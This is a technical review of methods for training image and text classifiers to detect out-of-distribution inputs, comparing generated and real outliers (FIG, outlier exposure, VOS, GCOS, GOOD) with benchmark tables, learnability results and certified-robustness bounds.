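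Starting the sampler from noise does not guarantee that the classifier will detect noise well. In the first version, fine-tuning a Mini-ImageNet classifier with FIG raised its AUROC for detecting Gaussian noise from 70.4% to 84.1%, but fine-tuning on Gaussian noise itself gave 100%. The sampler changes the noise before the classifier trains on it, so the classifier may never learn to be uncertain about unaltered noise.

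Zhao and colleagues have released their code, but there seems to be no independent replication of FIG, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark does not include it. Among more recent methods, Li and Zhang's samples features instead of pixels; they consider earlier synthetic outliers either poor in quality or resource-intensive to produce. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers a diffusion model towards generating unfamiliar images.

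## Other sources of training outliers

FIG generates its outliers from the same classifier it then corrects. Other methods collect real images, sample points in the classifier's feature space, or steer a pretrained image generator. Like FIG, most of them keep the cross-entropy loss on the training data and add a penalty on the outliers.

### Real images from other datasets

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, needs a large collection of unlabelled images whose content differs from the training data, but it doesn't need to generate any. Each training step uses a batch of these images alongside a batch of training images, and the loss pushes the classifier's output on the unlabelled images towards a uniform distribution.

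For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing everything that also appears in CIFAR. For larger images they used ImageNet-22K. The table shows averages over several test datasets, none of which supplied training outliers. The false-alarm rates are again for a detector that catches 95% of the OOD images.

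| Training data | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

When Hendrycks and colleagues reran the joint GAN of Lee and colleagues, training on real outlier images worked far better than training on generated ones. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the false alarm rate, while real outliers cut it from 32.3% to 11.8%.

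The hardest test for the CIFAR-10 classifier was CIFAR-100, where false alarms fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and CIFAR-100 is a labelled subset of that dataset. No image appeared in both the training outliers and the test set, but their shared source means the result somewhat overstates how well the method works.

### When the outliers are too narrow

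Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers. It did badly on other photographs in the comparison with a reject class, which shows the risk of relying on one narrow dataset. They also trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The table shows the percentage of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Test images | SVHN classifier, ordinary | SVHN classifier, CIFAR-10 outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN outliers |
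|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the outliers | 47.4 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The house-number classifier learned to detect all the kinds of outliers it was tested on, while the CIFAR-10 classifier became almost perfect at detecting house numbers but slightly worse at detecting other photographs. Testing the CIFAR-10 classifier only on house numbers would have missed that decline.

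Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to house numbers being unrepresentative of the other test images. The asymmetry makes sense because the ten kinds of animal and vehicle have little in common except that none is a digit, so a classifier can hardly become uncertain about all of them without becoming uncertain about anything that isn't a digit. But a network can become uncertain about house numbers simply by recognising digits, which doesn't make it uncertain about a photograph of a bedroom.

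Hendrycks and colleagues measured how varied the outliers need to be. They used some of CIFAR-100's classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The score was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes barely helped. The number of images mattered much less. Cutting 80 Million Tiny Images down to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference, whereas using all of CIFAR-10 as outliers, with 50,000 training images but only ten classes, hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier.

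Harder outliers do not always improve detection either. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were difficult for the classifier, detection improved on the hardest test images but got slightly worse on noise. This result is relevant to FIG, which trains only on samples that its search has made difficult.

### Sampling from the tails of the classes

Collecting varied images and checking them for known classes takes work, and for some kinds of data there is no suitable collection. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis, need only the training data. They sample outliers among the classifier's features, which have far fewer dimensions than images. During training, VOS repeats these steps:

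1. Store the features h(x) of recent training examples, in a separate queue for each class. The features come from the layer just before the logits.
2. Compute the mean μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes.
3. Draw 10,000 points from the Gaussian N(μ_k, Σ) and keep only the least likely one as an outlier v.
4. Multiply v by the weights of the last layer to get its logits, and compute its energy E(v) from them.

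The loss then trains a small network φ to tell outliers from familiar examples by their energy alone:

average over outliers of log[1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))] + average over ID examples of log[1 + exp(φ(E(x)))]

Both terms are small when φ is high on outliers and low on familiar examples. A new input x gets the score 1/(1 + exp(φ(E(x)))), which is close to 1 if x looks familiar. This loss has no margins to tune, unlike Liu and colleagues' energy margin loss.

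For a classifier with 128 features, VOS's outliers are only about a quarter further from the class mean than ordinary members of the class, if the features really are Gaussian. A typical draw from the Gaussian is about √128, or 11.3, standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in all 128 directions add up. The least likely of 10,000 draws is about 14 standard deviations away.

On CIFAR-10, the energy score on an ordinary classifier had an average FPR95 of 33.01% with one network and 27.44% with another. VOS lowered these to 24.87% and 22.47%. Accuracy on the first network fell from 94.84% to 94.68%.

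Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. They therefore compared sources of outliers on a detector trained on 20 kinds of object. The OOD images came from COCO. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they checked by hand that none of the images contained any of those 20 kinds.

| Source of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.69 |
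| GAN images | 83.67 |
| Training features with added noise | 68.02 |
| Gaussian noise in place of features | 85.98 |
| VOS | 88.70 |
| Real images (outlier exposure) | 90.18 |

Plain noise gives nearly half of VOS's gain, which I find more surprising than VOS's lead. Adding noise to real features does great harm, presumably because the noisy features are too similar to those of familiar objects. Real images are still best, by 1.5 points, although that row uses a different loss.

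The loss matters as well. Assigning the same outliers to a reject class raised FPR95 from 47.53% to 65.25%. This result counts against the advice of Vernekar and colleagues, who had recommended a reject class for outliers near the data, where VOS puts them.

Like the feature outliers of Li and Zhang, those of VOS cannot directly correct feature collapse.

### Constraining where the samples fall

A point drawn from the tail of one class may land between that class and its neighbour, where the classifier has to draw a boundary anyway. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) aim to place outliers on the other sides of each class, where ordinary training leaves confidence high. Their method, GCOS, creates outliers by moving away from the class mean only along directions in which the class varies little.

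Principal component analysis finds these directions. It splits the variation of a class's features into perpendicular directions v_i, each with a variance λ_i. GCOS sets aside the leading directions that account for 90% of the variance and picks a direction v from the rest. An outlier is then

z = μ + αv,

with the sign of v chosen at random. What remains is to choose the distance α. GCOS measures how unusual a point is with a squared Mahalanobis distance,

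S(z) = Σ_i [(z − μ) · v_i]² / (λ_i + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Before each epoch, it computes S for familiar images held out from training and records the 95th and 99th percentiles for each class. A binary search finds the two values of α at which S(z) reaches these percentiles, and GCOS draws α uniformly between them. By this measure, the outlier is as unusual as the strangest few per cent of familiar images.

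In the same Gaussian example, with 128 features, the 95th and 99th percentiles of S are about 155 and 168. A GCOS outlier therefore lies √155 to √168, or 12.5 to 13, standard deviations from the mean, slightly closer than VOS's 14. But a GCOS outlier's distance is all in one direction, whereas a VOS outlier's is spread over all 128, with about 1.2 standard deviations in each. No real image would be 12 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction, so GCOS's outliers may be easier to recognise than their overall score suggests.

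The loss compares the outliers with familiar examples:

max(0, s(x) − s(z) + m)

Here s is a "strangeness" score based on energy. The margin m is the gap between the 95th and 50th percentiles of s on the current batch, so it adapts during training. As printed, s lacks the minus sign that energy has. This is probably a misprint, because without the sign the loss would make outliers look more familiar than real images.

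Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four problems in which the unfamiliar images closely resemble the familiar ones. The last column comes from a separate check with five random seeds.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary | VOS | GCOS | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digits in new colours | 85.60 | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
| Dog breeds | Similar breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
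| Industrial parts | Defective parts | 94.86 | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Retinal scans | Other eye diseases | 69.74 | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 |

GCOS has an average AUROC of 93.47% in the main results, the highest of the methods tested. Averaged over five runs, its AUROC is 91.40%, below the 91.97% reported for NCIS, which generates images with a diffusion model. On digits and dogs, the five-run averages for GCOS are also below the single figure for VOS. There are no five-run averages for the other methods, so the comparison is unsettled, but GCOS's lead in the main table may be partly due to a lucky run.

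Two of the four tests also use the term "out of distribution" loosely. A blue 7 recoloured red is still a 7, and a scratched metal nut is still a metal nut. In most benchmarks, the classifier would be expected to label both correctly, but a factory checking for defects would want it to flag the scratched nut.

On the usual near-OOD test, GCOS did worse than VOS, which samples from Gaussian tails. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 82.48% using GCOS and 87.08% using VOS's outliers and loss. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 72.53% and 76.47%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the two methods were practically equal, at 94.3% and 94.1%.

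Generating the outliers takes about 36 milliseconds per batch with ten classes. The time grows in proportion to the number of classes and reaches 3.8 seconds with 1,000, which would slow training considerably.

### Background patches and learned search

Training images contain material that belongs to no class, such as the branches behind a bird. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this material as outliers. A convolutional network computes a feature vector z_j for each region of an image and then averages these vectors. The method treats a region as background if the classifier, given only z_j, assigns the image's correct class a probability below a threshold. The threshold is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

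Fine-tuning then adds a penalty on the length of the background vectors, max(‖z_j‖ − μ, 0), where μ is now a fixed limit. Shorter feature vectors tend to give smaller logits. After fine-tuning, the features of real OOD images were also shorter, even though the training data included no such images. The background vectors come from real images passed through the whole network, so the penalty can change the early layers, which VOS's outliers cannot do.

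If the classifier mistakes part of a bird for a cat, that region also gets a low probability for "bird", and the selection rule would wrongly treat it as background. Such mistakes should become rarer as the classifier improves.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, work with graphs, such as molecules. An autoencoder turns each graph into a point in a space and arranges the points in clusters. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to sample, moves through this space in steps, and a decoder turns the places it visits into artificial graphs for training the detector.

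For each cluster, the agent's reward depends on its distance d from the centre, the cluster's radius r and a safety margin δ:

−[1 − (d − r)/δ]² if d < r + δ, and 0 otherwise

With r = 2 and δ = 1, the agent is penalised by 1 at the edge of the cluster, 0.25 halfway through the margin, and 0 at a distance of 3 or more. A sphere around all the data keeps the agent from moving too far away, and another term encourages varied moves near the edges of clusters.

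Sun and colleagues report the best results on 12 of 25 benchmarks. They criticise earlier methods for relying on fixed rules about distance or density, but their reward is also a fixed rule about distance. It does not depend on whether the detector gets a sample wrong, so the agent is not rewarded for finding the detector's mistakes, which FIG's much simpler search does look for.

### Steering a diffusion model

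None of the feature-space methods gives a picture that one can look at. A diffusion model can produce realistic ones. It learns from images with added noise,

x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · noise,

where x_0 is a clean image and ā_t falls towards zero as t grows. A network learns to predict the noise in x_t, and subtracting its prediction gives an estimate x̂_0 of the clean image. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

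Gao and colleagues' method, GOOD, leaves the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, unchanged. It adds a push, computed from the trained classifier, at every denoising step. The push has two versions.

**Image-level guidance** raises the energy of the estimated clean image, using the same formula as Liu and colleagues' energy score. The gradient is

∇E(x) = −[p(1 | x)∇f_1(x) + … + p(C | x)∇f_C(x)],

so each class counts in proportion to its probability. If the classifier is sure that it sees a hen, nearly all of the push goes into lowering the "hen" logit. The pictures become more abstract overall, with strange colours and materials, but often keep the outline of a hen. (An appendix prints this term with the opposite sign, which would make the image more hen-like.)

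**Feature-level guidance** raises the distance between the image's features and those of the training images. GOOD scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

D_k(x) = ‖z/‖z‖ − z_(k)‖

Following this gradient produces features that are rare in the training data. The pictures still look realistic but have odd details, such as distorted fur or a bird in an unusual posture.

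Each image starts from a prompt such as "a high-quality image of" followed by the name of a known class, which keeps it near the training data. Gao and colleagues vary the strength of the guidance because weak guidance gives images too close to the known class, while strong guidance gives images too easy to tell apart from it. For ImageNet-100, they made 12,500 images with image-level guidance and 10,500 with feature-level guidance, then fine-tuned the classifier on them with VOS's loss.

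### Results and limits of GOOD

On ImageNet-100, GOOD's FPR95 averaged 17.68% over four test datasets, compared with 33.89% for the best rival, NCIS. An ablation, which removes parts of the method in turn, shows where the improvement comes from.

| Outliers and score | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 48.68 | 89.46 | 87.64 |
| Image-level guidance only, energy score | 32.23 | 92.29 | 86.98 |
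| Feature-level guidance only, energy score | 32.93 | 91.98 | 87.24 |
| Both, energy score | 30.82 | 92.81 | 87.16 |
| Both, combined score | 17.70 | 96.28 | 87.16 |

The generated images lower FPR95 by about 18 points, and changing the detection score lowers it by another 13. Without the new score, GOOD's FPR95 is only 3 points lower than that of NCIS, and its AUROC is slightly below NCIS's 93.32%.

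The new score combines the nearest-neighbour distance D with the rescaled energy Ê:

w · D(x) + (1 − w) · Ê(x), with w = 1 − exp(−a · KL(q_test ‖ q_ID))

The two q's are the distributions of distances in the test set and in held-out familiar images, and a is a positive constant. The detector therefore needs the whole test set before it can score one image. This gives it an advantage over methods that score each image alone, but a self-driving car could not use it in this form. The ablation also has no row for the combined score on an ordinary classifier, so we can't tell how well that score would work without outliers. It might work well on some data, since nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary classifier gave an FPR95 of 12.92% for photographs of textures, against GOOD's 19.51%.

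With CIFAR-100 as the training data, average FPR95 fell from 48.31% to 19.50%, but very unevenly:

| OOD images | Without outliers | GOOD |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 31.24 | 0.07 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 42.82 | 6.09 |
| SVHN | 48.29 | 6.65 |
| Textures | 53.97 | 29.79 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 65.24 | 54.92 |

Three of these datasets show scenes, yet GOOD detects nearly all of the iSUN images and fewer than half of those from Places365. The content of the pictures can hardly explain that difference. FIG also did best on resized LSUN images, and I suspect resizing is the cause here too, since GOOD shrinks its generated pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. Dream-OOD, an earlier diffusion method that alters the text embedding instead of steering the denoising, has a similar pattern, with 1.10% on iSUN but 70.85% on Places365, which is worse than training without outliers.

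Gao and colleagues acknowledge that GOOD is limited by its diffusion model, which can supply only the kinds of image it has learned to make. They blame this for the weaker results on textures. Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of captioned web pictures, so GOOD is in a sense an indirect form of outlier exposure, and we shouldn't compare it with FIG or VOS as though all three used only the training data.

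Guidance makes each image take about 5.7 times as long to generate, but GOOD needs only about a fifth as many images as earlier diffusion methods, so the total generation time is similar.

### GOOD compared with FIG

FIG and GOOD both follow the gradient of a finished classifier without training a new generator, but they follow it in opposite directions. FIG lowers the classifier's energy, which usually leads to confident predictions. GOOD raises the energy, which leads to images that the classifier already scores as less like its training data. Like Lee and colleagues' joint GAN, GOOD therefore has the drawback of moving away from the classifier's confident mistakes.

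One of GOOD's experiments suggests why it does not search for confident mistakes. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on five of CIFAR-10's classes and steered a diffusion model that had learned all ten. When they steered it towards low energy, the samples gathered in the five known classes. A generator that makes only realistic images reaches low energy most easily with images of known classes, which are useless as outliers. FIG can aim for low energy because nothing in its search favours realistic images.

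FIG finds real errors of the current classifier, but on unrealistic images. GOOD's pictures look like photographs or drawings, but the most weakly guided ones probably show ordinary hens, in which case the loss trains the classifier to treat hens as unfamiliar. That may be part of why accuracy fell by half a point. GOOD also makes all its pictures before fine-tuning begins, so they don't adapt as the classifier changes. When Zhao and colleagues froze FIG's generator in the same way, detection got worse.

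A natural next experiment would be to prompt the diffusion model for objects outside the known classes and guide it towards images that the classifier labels with high confidence. The prompt would keep the images outside those classes, as long as the guidance was too weak to override it.

### Outliers for text classifiers

FIG's sampler adjusts pixels by small amounts. This has no direct equivalent in text because there is nothing halfway between two words. Outlier exposure avoids this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues split WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into sentences and used them as outliers for three text classifiers. The classifiers were trained to be uncertain about these sentences while still labelling their own texts. Here the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar ones.

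| Task | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 42.4 | 4.9 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Types of question | 43.5 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 74.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The choice of collection mattered little. With books from Project Gutenberg in place of Wikipedia, the AUROC for film reviews was 90.1%. Formatting mattered much more, because a network can reduce the penalty by detecting a superficial difference between the outliers and the training texts, without learning anything about unfamiliar content. Detection improved significantly once Hendrycks and colleagues processed the outliers to look more like the training texts.

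## When training on outliers helps and what it costs

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Zhang and colleagues provide the main independent comparison. They train the same network three times with each method and use different classes for the training outliers, tuning images and test images. In an earlier version of their benchmark, the training outliers shared classes with the test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

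They also leave out the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files that Liang and colleagues prepared, because obvious artefacts make those images trivial to detect. If Zhao and colleagues used the same files, the artefacts probably explain part of FIG's large lead over noise there.

### Real and synthetic outliers compared

The training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers are ImageNet photographs from 597 classes that do not appear in the test sets. The ImageNet-200 classifier covers 200 ImageNet classes, and its training outliers are photographs from the other 800. The table gives average AUROC for ResNet18.

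| Training and score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Ordinary, energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 |
| VOS (synthetic outliers) | 87.70 | 90.83 | 80.93 | 81.32 | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| Outlier exposure (real outliers) | 94.82 | 96.00 | 88.30 | 81.41 | 84.84 | 89.02 |

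The benchmark does not include FIG. The most similar method in it is probably VOS, which samples outliers in feature space. VOS ranks inputs by energy, so the fair baseline is the energy score on an ordinary classifier, and VOS gains almost nothing over it. Only its 1.55-point lead on far images for CIFAR-100 is larger than the variation between training runs. Du and colleagues had found in their own tests that VOS cut average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 8 points.

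For ImageNet-200, NPOS, another method that synthesises feature outliers, did better on far images (94.49%) but worse on near ones (79.40%). It also trains the network with a different loss, so the outliers may not explain either result. *BootOOD* (2025) reports competitive or better results for synthetic outliers on the same three datasets, but these results again come from the method's designers.

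Real outliers helped much more, at least on CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near-OOD result for CIFAR-100, an average AUROC of 88.3%, to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. The result on the other set, CIFAR-10, could still be poor, since 100% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.6% on CIFAR-10 would give the same average. For ImageNet-200, training on real outliers from 800 classes raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.1.

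Some methods match these gains on far images without training on outliers. LogitNorm, which rescales the logits to a constant length during training, reached 96.74% for CIFAR-10. A variant of the Mahalanobis score reached 82.92% for CIFAR-100 with no retraining.

### ImageNet with all its classes

Zhang and colleagues have no results for outlier training on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They found it hard to collect outliers that did not overlap with the test images, and VOS needed more computation than they had.

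Rescoring did best at this scale. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score, raised AUROC from 76.02% to 78.17% on near images and from 85.23% to 95.74% on far images. With AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, ASH reached 82.16% on near images. But on CIFAR-10, its near AUROC was 75.27%, well below that of plain confidence. ASH also did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the convolutional ImageNet network with a transformer.

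The case for training on outliers is strongest when the classifier is small and the outliers are real and resemble the inputs it will receive. The benchmark provides little evidence that synthetic outliers help.

### Known classes in unfamiliar conditions

Detectors often flag images of known classes as out-of-distribution (OOD) when only their appearance has changed. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to ImageNet's in-distribution test images, the near-OOD AUROC of plain confidence fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points.

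Training on outliers can make a classifier worse at labelling familiar objects in images that differ from its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same 597 classes of outliers, then tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on pictures of the same kinds of object from other collections. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these tests. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by only 0.43 points, so a standard accuracy test can miss most of the loss.

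The penalty narrows the margins between classes, which may explain this if unusual photographs of known objects resemble the outliers. FIG's outliers look less like photographs, which might reduce the harm on restyled images but not necessarily on noisy ones. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy only on ordinary test images, so their figures do not settle this.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

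Li and colleagues object more broadly that a classifier's confidence concerns which known class an input belongs to, not whether it comes from a different distribution, which is what a detector must determine.

A threshold on confidence can reject an in-distribution image and accept an out-of-distribution one. For example, ImageNet has classes for desks, keyboards, mice and monitors, so a good classifier should divide its probability among them when a photograph shows all four. Its low confidence is correct, but the threshold would reject the photograph even though it is in-distribution. A picture of stripes belongs to none of the classes, but it can get high confidence and be accepted if it happens to resemble one of them.

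Both errors occur in practice. Li and colleagues compared photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes with ImageNet photographs that people had given several labels. Scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. On striped textures, the same kinds of score did no better than chance.

Scores based on features fail through feature collapse instead. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

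To estimate how much information the features contain, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features of both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images for training. The classifier still could not completely separate the harder OOD sets from the ID images. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one cannot. Much of the detectors' other error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

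#### How far the objection applies to outlier training

Rejecting inputs by confidence score is defensible only when a system should reject ambiguous inputs as well as new ones, as many systems should. A self-driving car, for example, has good reason to hand control to a human whether an object is new or merely hard to identify. But a laboratory looking for new species among thousands of blurry photographs needs to tell the two apart.

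Training a classifier to give uniform predictions on outliers makes its confidence also reflect how likely an input is to be familiar, at least where the training outliers provide that information. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits.

Even after training on outliers, a classifier's confidence can be low either because the input is unfamiliar or because its class is unclear. An ambiguous familiar image can therefore score lower than an unfamiliar one that strongly resembles a single class. A reject class separates the two kinds of doubt, but how well it works still depends on which outliers are used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put cups and skyscrapers in a reject class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups,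 but did badly on hamsters and mice.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 work on whether any algorithm could solve OOD detection in general. To do so, an algorithm trained only on ID examples must have an error on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs that approaches that of the best available detector as the training set grows. The same algorithm must achieve this for every mixture in a given set.

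If every mixture is possible, no algorithm can succeed. Suppose that 20% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs fall in the same region. The best decision there depends on how common OOD inputs are:

- If they make up 10% of all inputs, the region contains 18% of all inputs as ID and 6% as OOD, so the detector should accept.
- If they make up half, the figures are 10% and 30%, so it should reject.

ID training examples give no information about which case applies. Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for AUROC. Although AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, the result holds because different OOD distributions can overlap with different parts of the ID data.

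Detection can be impossible even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps, and the algorithm cannot know which gaps contain ID inputs and which contain OOD ones. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so the result gives little reason to expect detection to work with a realistic training set.

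Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable under narrower assumptions, such as when the images are far OOD, meaning they clearly differ from the ID images in both class and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show what such assumptions can achieve. Suppose every OOD input lies more than τ from every possible ID input. A detector can then essentially use nearest-neighbour distance, accepting any point within τ of an ID training example and rejecting everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the ID region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for ID and OOD inputs that do not overlap but have no fixed gap between them, provided the density of one of the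 two changes smoothly.

Their guarantees can require very large training sets. To cover an eight-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, the detector would need at least 25 million examples, and each additional dimension multiplies that number by more than ten. Useful detection therefore depends on features that describe an image with far fewer numbers than its pixels do.

Training on outliers adds information that these theorems assume is missing. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) presents outlier exposure as a way to weaken the strong conditions in Fang and colleagues' earlier work. Real outliers can show which gaps in the ID data contain unfamiliar objects. FIG's samples come from the classifier itself, so they show where it is confident but add no evidence about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

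### Deliberately altered inputs

An attacker can alter an unfamiliar image to raise the classifier's confidence, and ordinary outlier exposure offers little protection. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports an AUROC of about 96% for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure and tested on CIFAR-100 images. Under attack, the AUROC fell to about 8%, which means an altered unfamiliar image nearly always got higher confidence than a familiar one.

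ACET offers some protection but no guarantee. FIG starts from noise and searches for any input that the classifier labels with high confidence, so it may never reach inputs close to a particular photograph. There seems to be no published test of FIG against such attacks.

#### Certified limits on confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate their upper limit on confidence by interval bound propagation, which has three steps:

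1. Replace each pixel value with the interval of values that the attacker could give it.
2. Carry the intervals through the network layer by layer, and calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could produce.
3. Use the final intervals to find the largest possible gap between the logits, which gives an upper limit on confidence.

For example, the small two-class network from earlier has logits max(0, x) and 3·max(0, x − 2). Both equal 3 at x = 3, so its confidence there is 0.5. If an attacker can change x by up to 0.5, the first logit lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and the second between 1.5 and 4.5. The gap between them is therefore at most 2, which limits confidence to 0.88.

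The true maximum is only 0.73, because the two logits rise together and cannot reach opposite ends of their intervals at once. The calculation does not account for this. Such errors can build up over many layers, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to keep the calculated limit low.

Training on outliers can produce useful limits on the classifier's confidence, even for kinds of OOD image not used in training, without much loss of accuracy. But the guarantee covers only small changes around a particular image, and the limit may not be low for every new image.

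The later method in *Provably Robust Detection* combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified detector, which estimates the probability s(x) that an input is familiar. The combined output is

p(y | x) = s(x) p_ID(y | x) + (1 − s(x))/C.

If the certified detector guarantees that s(x) stays below 0.2 under attack, confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 0.28, however confident the ordinary classifier becomes. On CIFAR-100 images, the method guarantees an AUROC of about 42% under attack, with accuracy similar to that of outlier exposure. The guaranteed AUROC is much higher than 8%, but still below the 50% expected from chance.

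#### Guarantees about false alarms

Conformal prediction, which Karzanov and Detyniecki explore, gives a different kind of guarantee by limiting how often a detector wrongly flags familiar images. It compares a new image's score with the scores of familiar images held out from training. If the detector flags an image only when its score is among the strangest 5%, it will wrongly flag at most about 5% of familiar images, provided that new familiar images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar images the detector catches.

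Adding a detector also gives an attacker a new target. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that existing detectors are easy to compromise. An attacker could, for example, make familiar inputs look unfamiliar to the detector so that the system keeps rejecting them.

### Costs

The table compares the main approaches. Accuracy changes are in percentage points on ordinary test images. They come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

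| Method | Extra data | Extra networks | Gradient steps per outlier | Training | Accuracy | Calibration risk on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy score | None | None | None | None | Unchanged | None added |
| Outlier exposure | Large set of real images | None | None | Fine-tuning or retraining | −0.41 to −0.55 | Known classes among the outliers |
| Joint GAN | None | Two | None | Retraining | −4.1 to +1.3 | Samples at the edge of the ID data |
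| ACET | None | None | 40 | Retraining | +0.4 | Probably low, since outliers are near noise |
| FIG | None | None | 10 to 100 | Fine-tuning | −0.3 to −0.7 | Later samples that resemble ID images |
| VOS | None | One very small | None | Retraining | −0.05 to −0.75 | Overlap between classes in feature space |
| GOOD | None beyond the diffusion model's training data | Pretrained diffusion model | Two per denoising step | Fine-tuning | −0.5 | Weakly altered pictures of known classes |

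Zhang and colleagues do not measure calibration, so the last column is inferred from how each method works. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. Suppose a familiar image clearly belongs to one of ten classes, but one in ten training inputs like it is an outlier, after accounting for the penalty's weight. With a uniform target for outliers, the confidence that minimises the training loss is then 0.91. If the classifier is always right about such images, that confidence is 9 percentage points too low, even though accuracy and perhaps AUROC are unaffected.

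Collecting clean outliers can take a lot of work. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) points out that keeping them clean gets harder as the collection grows, and that in-distribution images left among the outliers harm both training and detection. The paper replaces the penalty with a polynomial approximation that can weaken it on such images. FIG doesn't require collected outliers. GOOD, the method of Gao and colleagues, doesn't either, but it needs a diffusion model, and a suitable one may not exist for a medical or industrial classifier.

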